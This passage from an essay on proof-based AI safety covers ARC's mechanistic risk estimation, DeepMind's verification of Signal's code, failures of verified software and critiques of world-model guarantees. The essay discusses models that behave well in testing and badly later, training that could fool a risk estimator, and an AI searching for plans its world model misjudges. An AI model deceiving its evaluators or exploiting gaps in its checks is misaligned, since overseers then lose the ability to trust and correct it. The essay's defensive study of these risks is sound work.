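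*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a general way to grade explanations. A program calculates a bound on a network's performance from its weights and a proposed explanation. A more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound, and a simpler one should make the calculation quicker. The procedure does not require a person to have written the explanation or to be able to read it.

### Estimates instead of proofs

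ARC, the non-profit whose 256-input circuit appeared earlier, wants to calculate from a network's weights how often the network will do something, such as produce an output that a detector labels catastrophic, without needing a person to understand the network or a proof of the result. The calculation can rely on unproved assumptions. The most important is the presumption of independence, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out in 2022: treat events as unrelated until you find a reason to think otherwise.

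The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions are all true. Each is true for one input in a million. If they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding this by running random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ of them, whereas about 3 million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately.

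Now suppose that someone looks inside the network and finds that the first two conditions often have the same cause, so that whenever the first is true, the second is true half the time. The estimate becomes

10⁻⁶ × ½ × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻¹³

which is 500,000 times higher. If all three conditions always occurred together, it would be 10⁻⁶.

ARC calls its estimates "mechanistic" but admits that it has no exact definition of the word. Its working rule is never to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of the centre's researchers, illustrates the rule by estimating the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose you check 100 numbers and 60 of them do. Ordinary sampling would put the share at 60%. A mechanistic estimator could presume that the share is half and that the result for one number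 is no evidence about the others. It would then count the 60 known cases, presume half for all the rest, and estimate about 50.000001%.

The presumption is good here because the true share is very close to half. But the same rule can produce absurd answers. If an estimator runs a network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time, but has no other evidence that the output would be 1, it will still estimate the average output to be near 0. Its estimate can change only if somebody supplies an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

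ARC accepts this because it worries about models that behave well during testing and badly later. A thousand good answers from such a model would reassure anyone who extrapolates from samples, but an estimator that follows ARC's rule would not lower its estimate of the risk. The estimator would use explanations written in a formal language. ARC says these explanations could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person.

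### ARC's results against plain sampling

ARC judges its estimates by whether they beat the ordinary method of running random inputs and averaging the outputs. The talk *Low probability estimation* summarises an earlier project in which methods using a model's internals could beat such sampling for rare outputs of small transformers. The team then moved to simpler networks with random weights, which every network has before training.

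Their main technique is called cumulant propagation. In the earlier two-unit network, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂. If x₁ and x₂ are now independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of y can be calculated without running the network. A standard formula gives the average of each unit as 1/√π, about 0.56, so y averages about 1.13.

A further layer would also depend on how much y varies. Each unit has a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of about 0.68. If the units were independent, the variance of y would be the sum, 1.36. But whenever one unit is positive, the other is 0. Including this negative correlation lowers the variance to the correct value, 0.73.

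Cumulant propagation makes calculations like these for every unit, one layer at a time. The simplest version tracks averages and overall variance. Better versions also track correlations between pairs of units, then among three or four at once, and each addition requires more computation.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested the best versions of their method on random networks with 256 units per layer. For the same amount of arithmetic, these versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

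The advantage was larger for rare events. With 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than about 1 in 5,695, because it usually misses the event. With a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's method had a typical error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer (about 1 in 570,000). This result matters most for safety, since the failures people fear most may never turn up in testing.

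Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their method beats sampling once the network is wide enough. But the theorem is about the average over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee this for any particular network. ARC adds in its summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling, even though it does less arithmetic, because nobody has optimised it. The more fundamental limitation is that networks must be trained to be of much use, and training changes the weights. In a trained network, particular correlations among many units can become important, and the method ignores them. ARC has not yet solved this problem.

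### Could a machine do the understanding?

Gross and colleagues' proofs suggest an argument that humans don't need to understand the network. A short proof seems to need an account of the network's structure, but a machine could find that structure, use it to shorten the proof, and output only a theorem and a calculation for a kernel to check. People would then trust the bound without following its proof, as mathematicians do with Alpöge's proof.

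This seems logically right. People devised the 102 strategies, but the bounds would be just as valid if a machine had. Human understanding did help in practice, because an explanation drawn from one model led to programs that worked on all 151. A machine that wrote such a program could provide the same benefit. Engineers could rerun the program on a later model's weights, though the bound would probably drop if that model no longer worked in much the same way.

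It is much less clear whether short proofs exist for large networks. The compact proofs described here all concern small models of simple mathematical tasks. As the work on verifiers suggested, some networks probably have no short certificate, and some facts about a network may have no explanation for even a machine to find. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 on/off inputs whose output depends on only the first ten. By chance, it outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. Knowing that the other 90 inputs don't matter reduces the work from 2¹⁰⁰ cases to 1,024. But there is no reason why the figure is 49% rather than 50%, so finding it requires running all 1,024 cases. If a large model contains many such accidents, its shortest proofs could be too long to be practical.

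In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) make an optimistic conjecture about random networks that have a surprising property across an exponentially large set of inputs. They conjecture that every such network has a short piece of advice that lets a fast program recognise the property. The program must reject 99% of random networks whatever advice it gets, but it can accept some of the remaining 1% by mistake. Its acceptance therefore might not prove that a network has the property, and nobody has proved that such a program exists.

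A short explanation might also exist but be impossible to find. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, neither a person nor a machine could find the explanation. ARC proposes to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This would give the developer, who can see the training, a large advantage over anyone who receives only the finished model.

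In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He writes that nobody can currently predict how often GPT-5.6 solves simple random maths problems except by running it and counting.

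David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, is more pessimistic. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argues that a machine with limited computing power must decide which parts of a network are worth explaining, and that this "seems extremely hard". ARC's side has replied that the plan now involves a family of estimators with different computing budgets, and no longer seems to require solving that problem. Matolcsi's objection may therefore be out of date, but showing that the new plan works will take results on trained networks.

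### What an estimate without a guarantee loses

A failed proof is easy to notice, because the checker rejects it or the bound comes out too low to be useful, but an estimate that relies on a false presumption looks the same as a good one. In the three-condition example, someone who overlooked a cause common to all three would report a risk of 10⁻¹⁸ when the true figure was 10⁻⁶. When a rare failure requires several things to go wrong together, overlooking a connection between them will often make the system look safer than it is.

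Training could make this worse. ARC hopes eventually to train models to lower their estimated chance of catastrophe. Such training would favour any weights that produce a low estimate, whether because the model is safe or because the estimator has missed something. ARC recognises this and wants estimators that remain reliable under such training. Wu and colleagues list networks chosen by an adversary among their unsolved problems.

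A small checker would not necessarily help, because ARC doesn't require the estimator to check the explanation it receives. Suppose a training process tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. A program that watched the search could report this but couldn't give a short proof, so the estimator would have to accept the report without proof. ARC thinks this is acceptable if the whole procedure has been shown to be accurate on average over training runs. ARC says that making the explanations checkable would multiply the running time by the number of parameters.

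An estimate may still be more useful than a weak proof. A proof that one of Gross and colleagues' models is right at least 35% of the time is certain, but a developer learns very little from it if the model is actually right 99.9% of the time. Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones, as ARC does, might overcome the problem of accumulating errors. The resulting estimate would be a reasonable way to compare two models or to decide where to look for faults, but it would not justify a claim that a particular failure can never happen.

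## What do proofs about the surrounding software establish?

A language model is far too large for today's neural network verifiers, but a prover can work through the software around it step by step, because that software consists of instructions with documented meanings. This software includes the operating system that runs the model, the cryptography that protects its weights and messages, the permission rules that determine which of its requests a computer carries out, and the program code that makes up much of its output. Like the bound on the infusion filter, a proof about such software can hold regardless of what the model outputs.

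### From source code to machine code

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the instructions that the processor runs. Take the part of the infusion filter that finds the smaller of x and 30, for whole numbers. On a 64-bit Arm processor, the compiled code might be:

```
mov  w1, #30
cmp  w0, w1
csel w0, w0, w1, lt
```

The names w0 and w1 refer to registers, small storage slots in the processor, and w0 starts out holding x. The first instruction puts 30 in w1. The second compares the two registers. The third leaves w0 unchanged if its value is less than w1's, and otherwise copies w1 into w0.

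Proving anything about this code requires a formal semantics, a set of rules giving the effect of each instruction on the registers and memory. By those rules, w0 ends up holding the smaller of x and 30, so the result is at most 30.

Suppose a bug in the compiler changed "lt" to "lo", which compares the registers as if they could never hold negative numbers. The processor stores −4 as the same bits as 4,294,967,292 (2³² − 4), so the code would replace a proposed rate of −4 with 30. A proof that the result is at most 30 would still succeed, but a proof that the code finds the smaller of x and 30 would fail. Researchers call this stronger property functional correctness, meaning that the program computes exactly what its specification describes. The source code would still be correct, so a proof about it alone would miss the bug.

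### Signal's cryptographic library

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs of this kind about Signal, a messaging app whose encryption protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation, down to its machine instructions. There were four kinds of property:

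- Handshake secrecy: outsiders cannot learn the secret that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
- Authentication: messages come from the person they appear to come from.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: once an attacker loses access to a device, fresh keys protect later messages again.

Researchers had proved properties of Signal before. In 2016, a researcher who later wrote Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (2026) analysed a model of the protocol. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about actual code, but only for the core of one new component. Chaudhuri and colleagues say theirs are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

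The researchers chose the binary because real vulnerabilities often arise where an implementation differs from its design, as they explain in ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). KRACK, for example, exploited a step that the 2005 proof's model left out. A proof about a binary can't leave out a step that the binary performs, but it may still establish the wrong security property.

People and AI models first translated Signal's security goals into Lean specifications, and human experts reviewed each one. Agents drafted the formal semantics of the processor's instructions, memory and system calls (requests to the operating system). Other agents, running on Google's Gemini Carbon model, then wrote the proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.

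According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the protocol and 5.3 million with the binary. The first part establishes that the protocol is secure as specified, and the second that the binary's instructions carry out that specification. If both are right, the binary is secure in the same sense.

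"Secure" has two technical senses here. A symbolic proof assumes that encrypted messages can be read only with the key, and covers everything an attacker could do by intercepting, replaying and recombining messages. A computational proof is more realistic because it treats the attacker as a program with limited computing power, and shows that any such program has only a tiny chance of success unless it can break one of the underlying ciphers. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. For a future attacker with a quantum computer, the team proved handshake secrecy only in the symbolic sense.

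DeepMind's summary of the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), puts the proof at over three million lines, and the paper puts it at about 6.5 million. The more important figure is the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and machine semantics that people have to trust, about one for every 250 lines of proof. As with Alpöge's proof, nobody needs to read the rest, but the kernel would not detect a mistake in those 26,000 lines. Agents audited the work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine again. This saves a great deal of reading, but people could miss mistakes in the parts the agents didn't flag.

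The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the code they analysed. To test whether the method could detect any, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into copies of the program. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Wired report that the flawed versions "could not be formally verified". The agents also produced machine-checked proofs that each flawed version violated a security theorem. These proofs are good evidence that the specifications were strict enough to exclude the two bugs. The failure to verify would be weak evidence on its own, because a prover can also fail on correct code. The team knew about both bugs in advance, so the test is less informative about flaws nobody has thought of.

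### Outside the Signal proof

The binary in the proof was a small command-line program, linked to libsignal, that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. The proof therefore doesn't cover group chats, the rest of libsignal or the Signal app's own code. Tom's Hardware notes that a proof like this probably wouldn't catch a malicious app that copied people's messages elsewhere, though the same article takes the result to mean that "Signal is safe".

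The proof also does not cover key generation, where a mistake can make keys guessable. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) gives the example of Debian, a version of Linux, whose maintainers introduced such a mistake when they changed the cryptographic library OpenSSL. If a messaging program used guessable keys, an attacker could read the messages even if every theorem about how the program handles its keys were true.

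The proof doesn't examine the low-level cryptographic routines either. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, it represents them by contracts, which state what each routine is supposed to do. Other projects are verifying such routines. Microsoft researchers have released verified code for two of them in the company's SymCrypt library, as described in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026). An AI system called CryptoProver has verified curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses. In principle, someone could combine such a proof with DeepMind's, but they would have to show that it establishes the same contract that DeepMind's proof assumes.

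They would also have to check which code runs. CryptoProver verified the library's portable version, which works on any processor, but not its faster versions, which use special instructions to process several numbers at once. An app that used a faster version would be running unverified code, even though another version of the library had been verified.

The app also relies on Signal's server. When a chat begins, the app asks the server for the other person's public key, which it uses to encrypt messages to them. *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats* (Hess, 2026) points out that a compromised server could supply an attacker's key instead. The app would then correctly encrypt every message to the wrong person. To defend against this, Signal uses a separate system in which three auditors check that the server behaves correctly. Users can also compare a number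 in person.

Proofs about software can also miss timing leaks. If a program takes slightly longer when a bit of the key is 1 than when it is 0, an attacker may be able to recover the key by measuring the running time. Cryptographers avoid this by writing code that follows the same path for both values. But in *Fast, constant-time, correct*, Bernstein (2025) lists cases where compilers turned such code into machine code with branches, which can take different times. He contrasts these failures with an advertisement for libcrux, a cryptographic library, which promised that formal verification gives the highest assurance that the code is "free of bugs". A proof about a binary covers the branches the compiler added, but it rules out timing leaks only if its model includes time. None of the four kinds of property proved for Signal concerns timing.

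A proof about one binary doesn't automatically cover the next release. Cryspen's proofs for Signal run whenever an engineer changes the code, and report an error if the change breaks a property they rely on. An AI system that can prove a new binary correct in days would make it practical to prove each release of much larger programs correct.

### Where verified software has failed

Three older cases, none of which involved AI, give some idea of how well such proofs hold up.

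CompCert is a C compiler. Its central theorem is that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies, which would rule out bugs like the changed comparison above. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the compiled programs' outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was probably wrong. The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in the compilers they tested, including the widely used GCC and LLVM.

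Csmith also found bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, but they were in parts that the proof did not cover. The verified middle part of CompCert had none of the errors that Csmith found in the same part of every other compiler tested. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no wrong-code bugs in the newest version. This is probably the best experimental evidence that verification works, because the researchers used the same test on verified and unverified compilers.

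One fault came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. Some PowerPC instructions store a number in only 16 bits, which limits it to between −32,768 and 32,767. The description omitted that limit, so the verified compiler sometimes produced instructions with numbers that didn't fit. The assembler, a separate program, rejected those instructions, and no faulty binary resulted.

The original proof of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years and shows that the code behaves as its specification says. Later proofs show that seL4 prevents one program from altering another's data without permission. For some processors, the developers have also checked the binary against the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

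The seL4 developers list other assumptions besides working hardware and correct assembly and start-up code. The unverified assembly code must manage the processor's caches correctly. Devices that can read and write memory without going through the processor, including the graphics processors that run large AI models, must be switched off or trustworthy. The proof that programs cannot read each other's secrets also assumes that nobody can extract information from timing. In 2018, researchers published the Spectre attacks, which use timing to read secrets from processors that are working as designed.

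The third case concerns distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it even if some of them crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy examined three such systems that had machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong answers. Eleven were in the shim, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. One of the tool bugs, in IronFleet, meant that a crash of the prover could count as a successful check.

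Chapar's proof assumed that the network delivers each message once. Real networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and the shim did not prevent this. A repeated message could therefore leave the copies inconsistent, even though the verified code handled every message as specified.

Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols by which the computers reach agreement. These protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the proofs covered them. As with CompCert, the proofs seem to have removed the errors they addressed, and the remaining ones were mostly where verified code interacted with something else. Engineers can therefore focus tests on those boundaries. A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues used for this could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

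Amazon combined proof and testing from the start when it built Cedar, a language for permission rules. Its engineers proved properties of a model of Cedar, such as that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. They then ran the model and the production code on the same random inputs and looked for differences. Disselkoen and colleagues report in *How We Built Cedar* (2024) that writing the proofs exposed four bugs and testing exposed 21 more. Testing cannot guarantee that the production code matches the model, but it takes much less work than a proof.

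### How often AI writes verified code

Proofs like seL4's were too expensive for most software, but AI has made them much cheaper. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Yao (2026) tested models on a benchmark of 423 specifications in Lean. For each specification, a model had to write a program and prove that the program met it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0% when it could search Lean's mathematical library, see Lean's error messages and try each task up to 50 times. Yao doesn't sell a prover, but a foundation linked to his supervisor, Max Tegmark, built the benchmark.

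This figure is more meaningful than the pass rate in Vempaty and colleagues' Dafny experiment, because here the specification was fixed and a model couldn't succeed by weakening it. However, benchmark tasks are much smaller than a real library. Yao concludes that the field needs harder benchmarks drawn from modern code.

Companies report similar success with their own products. Logical Intelligence says its *Aleph Prover* scored 94% on 100 tasks from real software, against 69% for the rival system Aristotle and 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It also reports a score of 100% on the Verina benchmark. These are a vendor's figures, and its market is increasingly crowded. Metz names &Truth and Axiom among the other start-ups trying to verify software with Lean.

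For whole libraries, the evidence comes from individual projects rather than success rates. CryptoProver verified curve25519-dalek in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in model fees, but only after people had supplied the contracts for its main functions and a library of trusted facts. A talk from Lean (2026) describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Anthropic's Claude to verify part of Move, a language for financial contracts, in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey had to devise the new proof strategies.

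DeepMind took four weeks to formally verify part of the Signal protocol, with a head start from Signal's earlier verification work. The company has not disclosed the cost of the work, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. In The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, Chaudhuri says there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software.

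### When proofs are cheap

Suppose a project needs one month to write a specification and nine months to prove that the code meets it. If AI makes the proof a hundred times faster, the total falls from ten months to about 1.1, and the specification now takes more than 90% of the time. Even an instant proof would leave the one month of specification. Chaudhuri and colleagues write, in a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Most of their own effort went into specifications.

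Cryptographers are unusually well placed to answer that question. Their algorithms have published standards, and they have spent decades working out what "secret" should mean. Most other software has nothing comparable, as Mike Dodds argues in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*. A team building an AI assistant for a hospital might have a few pages of requirements and a prototype that people seem to like. An AI system could write a formal specification from them in an afternoon, but somebody who knew the hospital would have to read it, and it might be thousands of lines long.

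Quick proofs help people read a specification, because an engineer can test it by proving its consequences and get an answer the same day. When a proof took years, people also had to choose a specification early and keep it, but now they can revise it and have an AI system redo the proofs.

But when proofs take little effort, developers can also easily prove whatever properties are easiest to state. They could advertise a thousand verified properties without having verified the one that matters, and customers might reasonably be impressed by the number.

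### Permitted actions

Proofs about the surrounding software help AI safety most clearly by ruling out flaws that an attacker could exploit. Yao notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory rules out a whole class of such flaws, whether the attacker is a criminal or the AI system that the program is supposed to restrict. A capable attacker would then target the parts that the proof assumes are correct, such as devices with direct access to memory or the code in the shim, but these are a much smaller area to defend.

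Proofs can also rule out forbidden operations. Suppose an AI assistant can read and edit patient records but must never delete one. Engineers could prove that no sequence of requests from the assistant causes a deletion. The assistant could still blank out every record, because that is an edit. The engineers could then make the software keep every earlier version, and prove that it does, so that any overwritten contents could be recovered.

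But rules about reading, editing and deleting can't distinguish a good edit from a bad one. Correcting a dose from 30 to 3 and wrongly changing it from 3 to 30 are the same operation on the same field. A rule could cap the dose, as the infusion filter does, but either dose may be right for some patient. Whether the edit is a mistake depends on facts about the patient that the permission system doesn't have.

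Advice and persuasion are harder still, because the harm comes from what a person does after reading the output. If an AI system writes a message that persuades someone not to take their medicine or to send money to a thief, a verified messaging program will still encrypt it and deliver it unaltered.

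## Does a proof about a model of the world hold in the world?

A proof that an AI system never makes a harmful change to a patient's dose has to describe the patient as well as the software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan to make such proofs possible for AI systems in general. It is probably the most ambitious plan for using proof in AI safety, and it depends on people being able to describe the relevant part of the world accurately enough.

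### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model mathematically describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification formally defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether an output meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate if it does. No output takes effect until the verifier approves it, so nobody needs to understand how the AI works.

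Suppose an AI system proposes rates for a sedative that lowers blood pressure. The world model is

pressure = 100 − kr

where r is the rate in millilitres per hour and k is the patient's sensitivity to the drug. Nobody knows this patient's k, but the model assumes that it is between 0.5 and 1.5. The specification requires a pressure of at least 65. If the AI proposes a rate of 20, the lowest possible pressure is 100 − 1.5 × 20 = 70, so the verifier approves it. A rate of 30 could lower the pressure to 55, so the verifier rejects it, even though a less sensitive patient would be fine.

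Dalrymple and colleagues call this way of handling uncertainty nondeterminism. The model includes a range of possibilities without giving their probabilities, and the verifier has to check them all. They recommend it for human behaviour, because they doubt that a model of people could be both accurate and understandable. Such a model doesn't have to be precise, as long as its range includes the truth. But if this patient's k is really 3, a rate of 20 will lower the pressure to 40, and nothing in the certificate will show this.

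A model can also include probabilities. If it has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, then a system that someone has proved safe for n steps should stay safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and the system makes one decision a second, the formula guarantees only about a 92% probability of staying safe through a day's 86,400 steps. Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certificates that expire after a short time, so that the system must stop or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier renews them. They also want a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup that can take over.

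They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives three levels from each scale.

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | No model needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
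| Specification (0–7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read |

The cap on the infusion filter is at the top of the first scale, but only because it involves no claim about the patient. A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, which means people don't have to be able to read the proof because they can rely on a small checker instead. But they think people should ideally be able to understand and audit the world model, so their plan still needs human interpretation there.

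### Harm ruled out by physics

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of very capable AI. They start from the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible. They want chips that run only programs carrying a proof of compliance, and drones and DNA synthesis machines that won't operate without a proof of safety. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said he meant "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics".

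A proof shows that something is impossible only in a formal description of the machine, so an AI that found a fault in the description might still be able to do it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Their remedy, taken from Tegmark and Omohundro, is to start from simple components, such as sensors and memory, and prove from physics that each one works and will reveal any tampering.

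The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objects that such a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those domains. This seems right, since a better theory of quantum gravity is unlikely to change how a drone flies. The computation required is a more serious obstacle. Goertzel suspects that such a proof is possible only for an imaginary AI with infeasible computing power, and Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the computation to be immense.

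Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the powerful systems people deploy to be ordinary verified code, written with the help of neural networks. Tegmark later concentrated on this part of the plan, and in another talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he reported that AI could write code and prove it correct for 82% of tasks in Dafny and 27% in Lean. Yao has since measured much higher rates on Lean tasks.

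### The moon over Thule

Doubts about models are much older than these proposals. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The people assessing the threat were sceptical, because the system was new, tensions were fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen, and the radar was picking up its own signals reflected from it, which the designers had not anticipated.

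Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whether a proof that the program was correct would have prevented the false alarm. His argument that it would not goes roughly as follows:

1. A computer acts on a model, and every model leaves things out. For example, traffic lights that detect vehicles by their metal may miss a bicycle.
2. The computer's actions take place in the real world, which includes everything the model leaves out.
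3. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and people write both in terms of the model.
4. Nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world.
5. So a proof of correctness cannot guarantee that the computer will do what people want.

Smith thought computer scientists should stop calling this "correctness" and call it "relative consistency".

The first three premises are hard to deny. The fourth is true of a general theory, but engineers can test a particular model by comparing its predictions with what happens. Smith himself thought people should trust a program mainly because it had worked for a long time in its real setting, with a proof as added insurance. So his argument refutes the claim that a proof alone can guarantee safety, but it doesn't settle how much confidence people can get from a proof combined with measurements.

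He was writing about missile defence, where nobody can get the right measurements without testing the system in a real nuclear war. A simulated war doesn't provide them, because programmers build the simulation from the same kind of model. Developers who want to prevent an AI catastrophe face a similar difficulty.

### Can anyone verify a physical machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer made a related objection that caused a much bigger row. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which take part in physical causes and effects. His argument has three premises:

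1. Deductive proof can establish facts with certainty only about abstract structures.
2. A computer running a program is a physical system.
3. People can learn how a physical system behaves only through experience.

He concluded that no proof can guarantee what a running program will do, and that verification as a completely reliable method was "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter to the journal, part of *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said he had attacked a straw man, because researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware and had carefully described the limits of their proofs. They added that researchers had applied verification to compilers, operating systems and hardware, as well as to abstract programs.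 They also thought his reasoning would count against most of theoretical computer science.

Fetzer replied that he had found the ambition he criticised in the work of two leading computer scientists, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra. He also pointed out that verified hardware is still a physical object, so it can be verified only in what he called a "relative" sense, not conclusively. He denied having called verification useless. He objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

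Both sides therefore accepted that a proof about a machine depends on a description of the machine, but they disagreed about whether anyone had claimed more than that. Thirty-four years later, Tegmark and Omohundro came close to claiming more when they described hardware whose rules would be "provably physically impossible" to break. Fetzer's objection applies to that claim, but it has much less force against Dalrymple and colleagues, who define their guarantee as relative to a world model.

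### The chance that the model is wrong

Simple arithmetic shows how much a doubtful model weakens a proof. Let H be the event that the system causes harm, and let A be the statement that the model is adequate. Then

P(H) = P(H given A) × P(A) + P(H given not A) × P(not A)

Since no probability is more than 1, it follows that

P(H) ≤ P(H given A) + P(not A)

The proof limits only the first term. If that term is at most one in a billion and people are 99% confident in the model, the bound is

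0.000000001 + 0.01 = 0.010000001

or about 1%. A better proof that reduced the first term to one in a trillion would still leave a bound of about 1%. Raising confidence in the model to 99.9% would cut it to about 0.1%.

This is an upper limit, and the real risk may be much lower, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If the monitor and backup prevented harm in 99% of the cases where the model was wrong, the second term would fall from 1% to 0.01%. Engineers would need evidence from realistic trials to support that 99% figure. The guarantee covers only the first term, and the monitor is there to reduce the second. It would therefore be useful even with a real guarantee, contrary to what some critics say.

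Dalrymple and colleagues would include doubts about the model in the proof, for example by spreading probability over many models. This helps when one of those models is close to the truth. But the designers at Thule could have spread probability over a hundred models of Soviet missiles, none of which included the moon. With many models, A would mean that the whole collection was adequate, and the inequality would still apply.

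Experience with ordinary decisions can also make people overconfident in a model that an AI uses for planning. Suppose the model is wrong about one plan in a thousand. An AI that searches for the plan with the best predicted result will choose a misjudged plan more often than that, because the model's errors make some plans look best when they aren't. An AI that wanted to cause harm could search for such plans deliberately.

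### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that adding a world model and a specification doesn't solve the safety problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather list what could go wrong and work out whether it would.

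Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model puts those beliefs in writing, where regulators and outsiders can challenge them, as they do in other safety-critical industries. This is a good reason to write a world model, and Hatfield-Dodds's list of dangers would be a sensible place to start. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true, so P(not A) doesn't fall until somebody finds and corrects a mistake.

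Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has far too many weights to reason about. Supporters answer that their verifier checks the AI's proposals against the world model, so it needs no proof about the weights. That works for a proposed pump rate, which is a single number. Hatfield-Dodds is sceptical of replacing neural networks with verified code, because he doesn't expect such code to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People would still want to use neural networks for those tasks, so the risks would remain.

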